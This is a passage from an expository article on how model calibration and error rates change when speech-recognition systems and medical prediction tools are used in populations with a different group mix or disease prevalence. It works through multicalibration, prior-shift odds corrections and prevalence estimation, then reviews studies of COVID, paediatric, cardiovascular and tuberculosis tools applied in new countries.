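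Another mistake is to take the errors on A and B from different tests. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports error rates of about 38% for two large models that score 2% to 3% on LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks. As the paper notes, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accent, because the recordings differ too. The same problem arises with *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 systems on African-accented English. Parakeet v2 had an error rate of 1.7% on LibriSpeech, but its error on African speakers ranged from 11% on conversations to 42% on sentences full of names and numbers, so the forecast would depend on which figure was used as "the error on African speakers". A usable gap between groups has to come from people doing the same task under the same conditions, as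 in the call centre recordings.

Conditions can also be worse in the new country than in the test, with cheaper microphones, darker rooms or less complete records. This usually raises the error on every group, so the formula's forecast is too low. It can also widen the gap between groups. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested the same recordings with and without added background noise. Moderate noise raised Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error from 5.8% to 7.4% on American accents and from 7.8% to 11.3% on Indian accents.

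Suppose a developer tests this model on clean audio in a country where 10% of the speech is Indian-accented, then sells it in one where 90% is. The average error is 6.0% in the first country, and the formula predicts 7.6% in the second. If the audio there is as noisy as in the experiment, the actual average error is 10.9%. The change in the mix accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the increase, and the noise accounts for the other 3.3.

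Other evidence points the same way, though it is less tightly controlled. In the Indian telephone recordings, Gemini 3 Pro's error was 13.4% on the quarter with the best audio and 23.4% on the quarter with the worst. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues found that the best systems had error rates of about 10–15% on controlled recordings and 27–34% on clips from internet videos. They deliberately chose difficult clips, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower.

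Worse conditions don't always mean more errors. Ginjala and colleagues also inserted long silences into the recordings, and the error of Whisper-large-v3 on Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%. On normal recordings this model sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, and the silences seem to have interrupted this. These episodes are rare but add many wrong words at once, so even the clean error rate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, although the test had 511 Indian-accented recordings. In a country where 90% of the speech is Indian-accented, the formula multiplies that uncertainty by 0.9, so the forecast average error ranges from about 9% to 40%. Where only 10% of the speech is Indian-accented, the same interval moves the average by less than four points, so a developer whose home country has that mix might never notice how uncertain the error rate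 for Indian speakers is.

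## How probabilities go wrong in the new population

Doctors who use a model's probabilities need good calibration as well as low average error. Calibration can fail because the mix of groups changes or because the disease becomes more or less common within a group. These problems need different repairs, and the wrong repair can make a correct probability incorrect.

### Errors that cancel at home

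Suppose the model in the 90/10 case gives many people a 20% risk, and 19% of the A patients among them turn out to have the disease, compared with 29% of the B patients. If 90% of the people with this score belong to A, the overall rate is 0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 29% = 20%. The company's calibration check looks perfect because a small overestimate for many A patients cancels a large underestimate for a few B patients.

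In the new country, 90% of the people with a 20% score belong to B, so the actual rate at that score is 0.1 × 19% + 0.9 × 29% = 28%. For every 10,000 people with this score, the clinic expects 2,000 cases and gets 2,800. Within each group, the scores and the case rate at each score are the same as before.

This calculation uses each group's share of the people with a given score, which can differ from its share of the population. If 5% of A patients and 10% of B patients have a score of 20%, B patients make up 18% of the people with that score at home and 95% in the new country. The observed rate at that score is then 20.8% at home and 28.5% in the new country.

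The amount of harm depends on the clinic's referral threshold. If the clinic refers everyone with a risk of 25% or more, it should refer the B patients whose true risk is 29%, but it refers none of them because the model scores them at 20%. This mistake affects about a tenth of the people with a 20% score in the home country and nine-tenths in the new one.

### Calibration within each group

If a prediction of 20% is correct for both A and B patients, it is correct for any mixture of them, because every weighted average of 20% and 20% is 20%. A company that calibrates its model within each group therefore doesn't need to know the group shares in the buyer's country.

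*HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) traces this idea to work on fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan first proposed that a model should be calibrated on each of several separate groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum extended the requirement to a large collection of overlapping groups and called it **multicalibration**. Overlaps matter because a model can be calibrated for women and for B patients but still be miscalibrated for women in B.

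In symbols, a model *f* is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every check *c* in a chosen collection,

|E[*c*(*f*(*x*), *x*) · (*f*(*x*) − *y*)]| ≤ α

Here *f*(*x*) is the predicted probability and *y* is the outcome, 1 for disease and 0 for none. The check *c* selects the people to examine. For instance, it may equal 1 for B patients with a score near 20% and 0 for everyone else. E is the average over the whole home population.

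Deng and colleagues give a procedure that can start from any existing model. It finds a check the model fails, shifts the scores of the people that check covers to reduce the failure, and repeats until the model passes every check. The procedure always stops, because each shift lowers the model's squared error by at least a fixed amount. In the example, it would raise the scores of B patients who now get 20% to about 29%.

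Statisticians who want to apply data from one population to another usually reweight the data, and they need new weights for each new population. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single multicalibrated model, built only from the original data, can compete with this approach. For the model to stay calibrated in the new population, the collection of checks must include the density ratio, which is how many times as common each kind of person is in the new population as in the old one (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*).

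In the 90/10 case, the ratio is 9 for every B patient and 1/9 for every A patient, so checks on the two groups are enough. If the B patients in the new country are also older than those at home, the ratio varies with age, and the checks have to cover different ages within B. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove a version of this result for checks that match the ratio only approximately, where the possible error grows with the size of the mismatch.

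Ye and Li also show that the guarantee is weaker for rare groups. The tolerance α applies to an average over the whole home population, so a large error on a few people can fit within it. If B patients with a 20% score make up 1% of the home population and the model's score is 9 percentage points too low for them, they add only 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 to the average, and the model passes a check with a tolerance of 0.001. For a population made up entirely of such patients, the bound is α divided by the group's share of the home population, which is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

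Meeting a stricter tolerance requires more data. Suppose the company has only 100 B patients with a score of 20%, and their true rate is 29%. The observed rate will typically be off by about 4.5 points, so the company could easily observe 24% and raise the scores by less than half the necessary amount.

The procedure also needs some way to tell the groups apart. Ye and Li tested this on simulated data with four groups, using a procedure that sorted people into score ranges and added or subtracted the same amount for everyone in a range. It did little to reduce errors within groups when it ignored group membership, but reduced them noticeably when it treated each group separately. In the same simulations, a random forest, a flexible model that averages many decision trees, was often more accurate overall than a simple linear model but had larger errors within groups. Choosing the more accurate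 model therefore doesn't ensure that its probabilities are right for each group.

Finally, people with the same data must have the same risk in both countries. Multicalibration on home data can't account for a difference in that risk.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Prior shift changes that risk. Suppose a model has two possible scores and gives the higher one, 60%, to 70% of people who have the disease and 20% of those who don't. In the training population, 30% of people have the disease, so out of 1,000 people, 210 with the disease and 140 without it get the higher score. The score is correct there, because 210 of those 350 people, or 60%, have the disease.

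Now suppose that only 5% of people in the new country have the disease, but cases and non-cases each look as before. Out of 1,000 people, 35 with the disease and 190 without it get the higher score. The true risk for these 225 people is about 16%, but the model still gives them a risk of 60%.

No model can stay calibrated through such a change in prevalence unless it predicts every outcome with certainty. Wu and colleagues describe the corresponding case, in which the checks may depend on the outcome as well as on the person's data. If one check equals 1 for people with the disease and 0 for everyone else, only a perfect model can pass it. The probabilities therefore need a correction for each new prevalence.

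The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Bayes' rule gives

odds of disease given *x* = (P(*x* | disease) / P(*x* | no disease)) × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of disease for a random member of the population. Under prior shift, the ratio in brackets is the same in both countries. Dividing the equation for the new country by the one for home cancels that ratio and leaves

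new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In the example, the prior odds fall from 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, so the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.123. The odds of 1.5 become 0.184, a probability of 0.184/1.184, or about 16%, which matches the count of 35 in 225.

| Model's probability (30% prevalence) | Corrected probability (5% prevalence) |
|---|---|
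| 10% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 15.6% |
| 90% | 52.5% |
| 99% | 92.4% |

The correction never changes the order of patients, so a clinic can instead keep the uncorrected scores and change its threshold. To refer people whose true risk is 20% or more, it would refer those whose uncorrected score is 67% or more.

According to Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, statisticians have known a special case of this formula since at least 1979, and banks often use it to adjust their estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. Tasche warns that the new prevalence alone doesn't determine the correction. In the example, the lower uncorrected score is 13.8%, and the average uncorrected score in the new country is 24.2%. Multiplying every score by 0.05/0.242 would also bring the average down to 5%, but it would give 12.4% and 2.9% where the correct values are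 15.6% and 1.9%. The odds formula is right here only because the change is a prior shift.

### When the formula doesn't apply

The first requirement is that the model is well calibrated in its home country. If it reports a 60% risk for patients there whose true risk is 50%, the formula gives 15.6% in the new country instead of the true 10.9%.

The formula also suits some medical questions better than others. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider prior shift plausible when the condition causes the data the model receives, as when a disease produces symptoms or marks on a scan. They distinguish this from cases where the data come first and affect the outcome, which is often a future event.

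Suppose 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers will develop heart disease. If 20% of people in the home country smoke and 60% of people in the new country do, the overall rate of heart disease rises from 8% to 14%. A smoker's risk is still 20%. But the formula adjusts only for the higher overall rate, so it would raise the smoker's probability to 32%, counting the effect of smoking twice.

A change in the mix of groups can make the formula give wrong results in the same way. In the earlier example, the overall rate of disease rises from 6% to 14% only because there are more B patients. A model that is well calibrated in each group needs no correction, and applying the formula would raise a correct prediction of 20% to 39%.

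### Estimating prevalence without labels

A buyer may not know how common the disease is in the new country, and confirming each patient's diagnosis can take months. But the model's scores for the new patients give some information about prevalence, because a population with more disease produces more high scores.

The **confusion-matrix method** uses the error rates measured at home. In the example, the model gives the higher score to 70% of cases and 20% of non-cases. If the clinic finds that 22.5% of its patients get the higher score, the prevalence *q* has to satisfy

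0.70*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) = 0.225

so *q* is 0.025/0.50, or 5%. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the method solves several such equations at once. A confusion matrix is the table of how often the model assigns each true class to each predicted class.

The other common method uses the probabilities themselves. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe the procedure that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It is a form of **expectation-maximisation (EM)**, a general method that alternates between estimating unknown labels and estimating the quantities that depend on them:

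1. Start with the home prevalence as the first estimate.
2. Correct every new patient's probability for the current estimate, using the odds formula.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. This average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, the first estimate is 30%, so the first round leaves the scores unchanged, and they average 24.2% over the new patients. The second round gives 20.2%, the third 17.3% and the tenth 9.2%. The estimate continues to fall towards 5%, where it stops because the corrected probabilities of 15.6% and 1.9% also average 5%. Stopping after three rounds would overestimate the prevalence more than threefold. A model that separates cases from non-cases better would need fewer rounds.

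EM depends heavily on calibration. If the model is overconfident and reports 80% and 5% instead of 60% and 13.8%, EM estimates a prevalence of about 16%. The confusion-matrix method still estimates 5%, because it uses only the share of patients with the higher score. Zhang and colleagues note that many modern models are overconfident and that EM needs every class probability to be correct, not just the confidence in the top prediction. But in earlier comparisons that they review, EM outperformed the confusion-matrix method when developers fixed the calibration first.

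The confusion-matrix method is sensitive to noise. With 1,000 new patients, the estimate of 5% will typically be off by about 2.6 percentage points, and it can come out below zero. The error is larger for weaker models because the method divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 70% and 20%.

Both methods fail if cases or non-cases look different in the new country. If a new scanner makes the model give the higher score to 24% of non-cases instead of 20%, 26.3% of patients get that score. Both methods then estimate a prevalence of 12.6%, more than twice the true figure.

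*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measured how much EM helps an imperfectly calibrated model. The model was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options without training on the specific task. Such a model has no home prevalence, so the paper used its average prediction on a set of examples instead. On resampled test sets, EM cut the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points for classifying financial news and by 1.8 points for detecting hate speech. The original calibration was worst on these two tasks, with errors of 9.5 and 27.9 points. The gains on the other three tasks were not statistically significant. Recalibrating with labelled examples cut the error much further, so a clinic that can get some local diagnoses should usually recalibrate with them.

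### Tests on 30 medical-imaging tasks

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effects of prior shift on real medical images. They trained neural networks on 30 public classification tasks of 1,200 to 121,583 images each, including X-rays, MRI scans, microscope images and pictures from inside the gut. They tested each network on a set with equal numbers of every class, then on increasingly unbalanced deployment sets, up to ten images of the most common class for each image of the rarest. In a task with two classes, diseased and healthy, that ratio changes the prevalence from 50% to about 9% or 91%.

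Calibration generally got worse as the mix moved further from the balanced one. Temperature scaling, the most popular recalibration method, did not solve the problem because it divides the log odds by a constant, whereas a prior shift adds the same number to every patient's log odds. This follows from taking the logarithm of both sides of the odds formula, and in the example the number is −2.1. A probability of 50% has log odds of zero, so temperature scaling always leaves it at 50%.

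Godau and colleagues added a constant for each class and weighted the calibration images to match the expected prevalence. This kept the calibration error close to zero even at the ten-to-one ratio, and it still worked when they added small errors to the prevalence estimates. Recalibration reduced the average cost of wrong decisions by 25% compared with the original scores. Thresholds chosen on the development images did not carry over to the new mixes.

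The shift also made test results a poor guide to performance. Without recalibration, accuracy on the deployment images differed from accuracy on the balanced test images by up to 0.18. With recalibration, the difference was as large as 0.41, probably because a model adjusted for one mix of diseases does badly on a test set with another. Expected cost, a measure that weights each class's errors by its prevalence in the new population, gave reliable estimates.

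Of 53 studies published between January 2020 and March 2023 that used these data sets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

Godau and colleagues created the prevalence shifts by resampling, so the images of each class came from the same sources before and after each shift. The results show that the correction works when only prevalence changes. A new hospital with different scanners would be a harder test.

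### When prevalence changes differently in each group

Prevalence can rise in one group and stay the same in another. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) give the example of a hospital that trains a model on 2019 data. By 2023, environmental factors have made the disease much more common in one group. They assume that cases and non-cases within each group look the same as before, and ask which of the model's properties still hold.

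Suppose the two-score model gives the higher score to 70% of cases and 20% of non-cases in both groups, and the clinic refers everyone with that score. The disease affects 5% of group A patients in both countries. It affects 15% of group B patients in the home country and 25% in the new country.

| | A, both countries | B at home | B in the new country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 15% | 25% |
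| Cases referred (true positive rate) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Non-cases referred (false positive rate) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All patients referred (selection rate) | 22.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Referred patients who have the disease (positive predictive value) | 15.6% | 38.2% | 53.8% |
| Missed cases per 1,000 people | 15 | 45 | 75 |

The true and false positive rates don't change because each is calculated only among people with the disease or only among people without it. The selection rate and the positive predictive value include both, so they change with prevalence. A hospital that promised equal miss rates across groups can still deliver them, but one that promised to refer equal shares of each group usually can't when prevalence changes, unless the model is useless or the changes in the groups happen to offset each other. Groups with equal miss rates can still have different numbers of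 missed patients, and in group B the number rises from 45 to 75 per 1,000 people.

Both rates stay the same only while the clinic keeps the same cut-off on the original scores. If it corrects the probabilities and then refers everyone whose corrected probability is above 20%, it refers different people, so both rates change.

When prevalence changes by different amounts in the two groups, each group needs its own correction. For a B patient with a 20% risk at home, the prior odds rise from 15/85 to 25/75, and the correct new risk is 32%. An A patient with the same score stays at 20%. Separate corrections require a record of each patient's group in the new country and an estimate of each group's prevalence.

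In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the gap in error rates between groups stayed at about 0.03 however far prevalence moved, while the gap in selection rates grew from near zero to more than 0.2. Their method estimates each group's prevalence without labels, corrects the probabilities and sets separate thresholds to equalise selection rates. On one simulated shift, it reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.020. Separate thresholds alone reduced it to 0.023, so the correction did little to narrow the gap further. Equalising selection rates also lowered accuracy by about 2% and raised the gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15. EM and the confusion-matrix method worked about equally well with at least 500 unlabelled people per group.

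### Removing demographic information can create the problem

Some developers try to make a model fairer by removing information about a person's group from its internal representation, the numbers a network computes from the data before making a prediction. This can damage calibration within groups. If the disease is more common in B, two patients whose data differ only in group can have different risks, but a model without group information has to give them the same probability.

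Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested this on five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks. They compared an ordinary model with models that remove group information in one of two ways. The stricter way makes the two groups' representations look alike overall. The other makes them look alike only among positive examples and, separately, among negative ones, so the groups can still differ in prevalence. To widen the difference in prevalence, the researchers removed half of the positive examples from one group.

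These are the results for a data set on income and for detecting edema, or fluid in the lungs:

| Task and model | AUROC | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, ordinary model | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Income, groups alike overall | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Income, alike among cases and among non-cases | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Edema, ordinary model | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
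| Edema, groups alike overall | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Edema, alike among cases and among non-cases | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The calibration gap compares groups by the difference between their observed rate and their average prediction. Parikh and colleagues chose it because a more common measure is biased when groups differ in size. The calibration gap grew in all four modified models, even those where the gap in error rates shrank. On the X-ray task, the AUROC barely fell, so a developer who looked only at AUROC and error rates would think the change had worked.

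A calibration gap of 0.10 between groups A and B can produce the cancelling errors described earlier. If a model's average prediction is right in a population that is 90% A, its predictions can average 1 percentage point too high for A and 9 points too low for B. In a population that is 90% B, the average prediction would then be 8 points too low.

Parikh and colleagues also changed the prevalence after training. The version that made the groups alike among cases and among non-cases kept its small gap in error rates, 0.05 before and 0.03 after. The stricter version lost the property it was built to have, and its gap in selection rates rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Both results fit Asiaee and Aryan's theory. But the removal of group information was never complete, since separate models could still guess people's groups from the representations somewhat better than chance. Complete removal might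 have larger effects.

Removing some group information can still help, because the ordinary models contained more of it than necessary. The less strict removal reduced the gap in error rates on most data sets with little loss in AUROC. But it made the probabilities worse, which matters most when users act on them directly.

### Using AUROC to check the diagnosis

A pure prior shift leaves AUROC (or AUC) unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how cases score relative to non-cases. So, as Tasche points out, if the AUROC has changed, the change in the population can't be a pure prior shift.

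Correcting the prior is also not enough when AUROC falls, because the odds formula keeps patients in the same order and can't restore the model's lost ability to rank them. If a model's AUROC falls from 0.85 at home to 0.75 in the new country, the formula may bring the average probability into line with the new prevalence, but the model will still rank cases below non-cases more often than it did at home. The clinic then needs to find out what else has changed. It may need to correct the readings from a different machine or retrain the model on local patients.

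An unchanged AUROC is weaker evidence that the probabilities are still right. Suppose a new scanner adds 10 points to everyone's score. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but every probability is wrong. Flores and colleagues make the more general criticism that AUROC measures how well a model would do if its calibration were perfect. It can't show whether a predicted risk of 20% is accurate.

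The test should also evaluate the model in each group separately, because a change in the mix of groups alone can change the overall AUROC. The model described earlier, which scores everyone in B above everyone in A, has an AUROC of 1 within each group. If prevalence is 5% in A and 15% in B, its overall AUROC is 0.93 when 10% of patients are in B and 0.97 when 90% are.

Unlike the methods for estimating prevalence, this test needs confirmed diagnoses from the new country. With only 50 cases and 950 non-cases, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, which is too wide for a clinic to tell whether a fall to 0.75 is real or due to chance.

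## What happened when medical prediction tools crossed borders

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published hundreds of models to predict which hospital patients would die or need intensive care. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) tested four of these models on 11,338 patients from India and eight countries in sub-Saharan Africa. They had found 144 models that predicted the right outcomes, but could not test the rest. They rejected 35 for likely bias in the choice of patients or measurements, and 11 because nobody would supply the full formula. The other 94 needed information that the hospitals' records mostly lacked, such as blood tests or scans.

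All four remaining models were built on data from small groups of patients in the first months of the pandemic. The first three predict death, and the fourth predicts admission to intensive care. The table gives the results for each.

| Where the model came from | Training patients (events) | AUROC reported by developers | AUROC in the nine countries | Observed events ÷ predicted events | Calibration slope |
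|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 392 (110) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Wuhan, smaller study | 296 (19) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 0.55 |
| Wuhan, larger study | 769 (30) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 4.36 | 0.79 |
| Sichuan | 763 (68) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The models ranked patients fairly well, two of them better than in their home countries, but their predicted probabilities were poor. The **calibration slope** measures whether predictions are spread out by the right amount, and its ideal value is 1. With a slope of 0.37, two patients whose predicted odds differ tenfold have true odds that differ only 2.3-fold, so high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. Three models overestimated risk for their highest-scoring patients, while the larger Wuhan model underestimated risk at every level. An overall ratio of actual to predicted deaths isn't enough to judge calibration,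 because the smaller Wuhan model overestimated risk for its highest-scoring patients even though total deaths exceeded its prediction by 32%.

Prior shift explains only part of the larger Wuhan model's error. About 4% of its training patients died, compared with 9% to 11% in the nine countries, depending on how Damen and colleagues counted. A pure prior shift would have made the true odds of death two to three times the predicted odds, but they were seven times as high. Patients in the nine countries were also much younger, with a median age of 43 compared with 61, so the model predicted that only 2% to 3% of them would die. Evidently, they were more likely to die than people in Wuhan of the same age with the same recorded illnesses. Fewer intensive care beds, undiagnosed illnesses or a habit of admitting only the sickest young people could each explain this, but the data are not enough to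 tell these causes apart.

Some of the failures had little to do with moving a model to another country. An earlier analysis of 46,914 patients in 18 middle- and high-income countries, cited by Damen and colleagues, found a calibration slope of 0.50 for the smaller Wuhan model, close to the 0.55 here. The model's predictions were too extreme in both analyses, as expected from a model fitted to 19 deaths.

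The averages also hide large differences between countries. In a tenth, similar country, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths for the UK model could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 5.70, so a health ministry there couldn't tell in advance whether the model would overestimate deaths or miss most of them. Damen and colleagues advise against using any of the four models in such countries without updating them.

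### A higher death rate in Kenya

A model for children with pneumonia comes much closer to a pure prior shift. Its developers used data on 14,665 children in seven Malawian hospitals, 3.2% of whom died. Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023), in *Pediatric prognostic models predicting inhospital child mortality in resource‐limited settings*, applied it to 50,669 children in 20 Kenyan hospitals, where 8.7% died. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.79 in Malawi to 0.77 in Kenya, and the calibration slope was 1.04. But the **calibration intercept**, the average amount by which the true log odds exceed the predicted log odds, was 0.81, so the true odds of death were about 2.2 times the predicted odds.

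Correcting for the change in prevalence would have multiplied the odds by 2.9, which is somewhat too much but far better than no correction. A child with a predicted risk of 5% had a true risk of about 11%, and the correction would have raised the prediction to 13%.

Prior shift is therefore a good description, though not the only possible one. The Kenyan data included children with several illnesses at once, and illnesses left out of the model also raise the odds of death. Half the children had no record of the arm measurement used in the model to indicate malnutrition, and 41% had no oxygen reading, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. The death rate ranged from 1.9% to 16.3% between hospitals. Unless the model's inputs account for that range, a single correction for all of Kenya would be wrong for many of its hospitals.

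Ogero and colleagues also tested three models from Uganda on 10,782 children in six Kenyan hospitals. All three underestimated the risk of death, with true odds 1.4 to 2.5 times the predicted odds, and their AUROCs fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.71–0.78. Prevalence doesn't explain the underestimates, because 5.3% of the Kenyan children died, compared with 5.0% of the 1,307 children with infections in the training data. Correcting for that difference would have changed almost nothing.

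In Uganda, 5.1% of the children had HIV and 15.9% were severely underweight, compared with 0.7% and 4.5% in Kenya, partly because the researchers had left out Kenyan children with diagnosed malnutrition. The models therefore predicted fewer deaths in Kenya, but children there died at the same rate as in Uganda, presumably from causes the models don't account for. HIV status also does little to rank children by risk where almost none of them have HIV. The training set contained only 65 deaths, so imprecise estimates probably contributed to the errors too.

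### Adjusting one number at two hospitals

Smart Triage is a model that sorts sick children on arrival into emergency, priority and non-urgent cases. It combines nine observations, including heart rate, temperature, oxygen level and whether the child looks pale. Its developers built it at a hospital in Jinja, Uganda. Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, tested it at two hospitals in Kenya and then adjusted only its intercept, the constant that sets the baseline risk. The outcome was mainly admission for more than 24 hours, but also included early deaths and referrals to other hospitals.

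| | Mbagathi hospital | Kiambu hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 2,539 | 2,464 |
| Children with the outcome | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| AUROC | 0.826 | 0.784 |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Effect of the new intercept on every child's odds | divided by 4.5 | divided by 3.7 |
| Emergency threshold, before and after | 40%, then 13% | 40%, then 10.8% |
| Non-urgent threshold, before and after | 8%, then 2.6% | 8%, then 2.0% |

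The original model greatly overestimated risk. Its average prediction, calculated backwards from the corrections, was about 31% at Mbagathi and 15% at Kiambu. The new intercept brought the predictions much closer to the observed rates. At Kiambu, where the slope was already 1.00, the adjusted model passed a statistical test of fit. At Mbagathi it still failed, because a new intercept can't correct a slope of 0.72.

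The old thresholds no longer worked after the adjustment. If Mbagathi had kept the 40% threshold, only children with an original score of 75% or more would have counted as emergencies. Dividing the odds by 4.5 turns the old 40% threshold into the new one of 13%, so the emergency group hardly changed, from 463 children to 458. Because this kind of recalibration keeps the children in the same order, it matters only when staff read the number as a probability or when the hospital takes its threshold from a guideline.

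A hospital can also change its priorities when it resets its thresholds, as Mbagathi did at the lower end. It raised its non-urgent threshold from 8% to the equivalent of about 11% on the old scale. That moved 282 more children into the non-urgent group, and the number in that group who needed admission rose from 17 to 23.

Kigo and colleagues attribute the overestimate to lower admission rates and to malaria. Malaria is common in Jinja and causes anaemia, which leads to pallor, while the Kenyan hospitals are in an area without local transmission. This partly fits a prior shift. But the outcome depends largely on a clinician's decision to admit, and clinicians in Jinja may have admitted children more readily. The study can't show whether the Kenyan children were less ill or were admitted under stricter criteria.

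The researchers calculated that they needed at least 1,117 children, 64 of them with the outcome. They collected data on more than twice as many at each hospital, over about 20 months. Correcting only the baseline takes less data. With 64 outcomes, the estimated odds would typically be within about 30% of the truth, a small error compared with a fourfold one. Checking the slope or the accuracy for particular groups of children takes far more data.

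### Heart-risk scores recalibrated from national statistics

A heart-risk score predicts events over ten years, so a country that wants to recalibrate one from its own patients has to wait a long time or find an old cohort. Health authorities often use national statistics instead. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, a review of guidelines, describes this approach for the European score SCORE2, whose developers sorted countries into four risk levels by cardiovascular death rates and calibrated the score for each level. A version for the Asia-Pacific region uses local risk factors and disease rates in the same way.

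*Validity of the models predicting 10-year risk of cardiovascular diseases in Asia*, a meta-analysis, found that four Western scores ranked Asian patients by risk acceptably but misestimated how high that risk was. One version of the US Framingham score overestimated risk, and the Pooled Cohort Equations, also from the US, underestimated it. The other two scores overestimated risk in men and underestimated it in women, so no single multiplier for Asian patients could correct all four scores.

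The effect of recalibration can also depend on the statistics used. *Cardiovascular risk prediction in India* applied the Framingham score to two urban Indian populations, both in its original form and recalibrated with each population's average risk factors and national death rates. Recalibrating with one population's averages raised predicted risks substantially for both sexes, while using the other's raised them distinctly only for women. The study compared only predictions, so it can't show which version is more accurate.

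*Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* recalibrated the Pooled Cohort Equations on one Singaporean cohort of Chinese, Indian and Malay participants and tested the result on another. The recalibrated version performed better than the original in both cohorts, but its predicted risks were still inaccurate for Chinese men and women and for Malay women. As in the 90/10 case, an adjustment that is right on average can still be wrong for particular groups.

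### Tuberculosis software and the threshold that moved from 50 to 3

Several companies sell software that examines chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The software scores each image, and people who score at or above a threshold have a laboratory test. The key measures are **sensitivity**, or the true positive rate, and **specificity**, the share of people without tuberculosis who score below the threshold.

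*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve products on the X-rays of 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The two best had AUROCs of about 0.90, and nine of the twelve were above 0.84, but thresholds from earlier studies worked badly. An evaluation of people being triaged for tuberculosis had found that CAD4TB, a Dutch product, reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50 out of 100. In South Africa, the same version at the same threshold found only 64% of cases. To reach 90%, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 3, which gave a specificity of 56%.

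*Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* (Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues, 2024) provides a third figure for the same version. The study included 1,392 adults in the Philippines, Vietnam, Uganda, South Africa and India who had coughed for at least two weeks. CAD4TB's AUROC was 0.90, and at a threshold of 28.6 its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity was 70%.

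A change in prevalence alone doesn't alter sensitivity, so the X-rays of the cases must have differed. The most likely reason is how the researchers found the cases. The five-country study enrolled only people with a long-standing cough, whereas 57% of the South African cases came from a national survey and had no symptoms. Early disease should leave fainter marks on an X-ray and so produce lower scores. Differences in X-ray machines may also have contributed. In Uganda, most of the images were scanned from film.

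Prevalence still affects what share of the people the software flags have tuberculosis. In the five-country study, 9% of participants in India and the Philippines had the disease, compared with 38% in Vietnam. Accuracy varied somewhat between countries, but if the pooled sensitivity and specificity held in each, 23% of the people flagged in India would have tuberculosis, compared with 65% in Vietnam. At the same threshold, India's laboratories would therefore receive many more negative samples per case than Vietnam's.

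The right threshold also differs between groups within one country. The Indian product qXR needed a threshold of 0.14 out of 1 to find 90% of cases among South Africans who had never had tuberculosis, and 0.34 among those who had. Old scars look like disease, so specificity in people with past tuberculosis was only 33%, half the figure for the others. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the scores of healthy and sick people overlap too much.

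The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that each tuberculosis programme calibrate its threshold locally, but doing so properly takes a large study. The standard method, which Qin and colleagues followed, requires 138 confirmed cases to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. At a prevalence of 2%, a programme would have to screen about 6,900 people to find them.

A tuberculosis screening project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, chose a referral threshold for its X-ray software, CAD4TB, without needing any confirmed diagnoses. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran CAD4TB on 641 X-rays from before the project adopted the software, when radiologists had referred 35% of people for a laboratory test. The team looked for the score that would refer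 the same share. It was 27, and they started slightly lower, at 25, to avoid missing cases.
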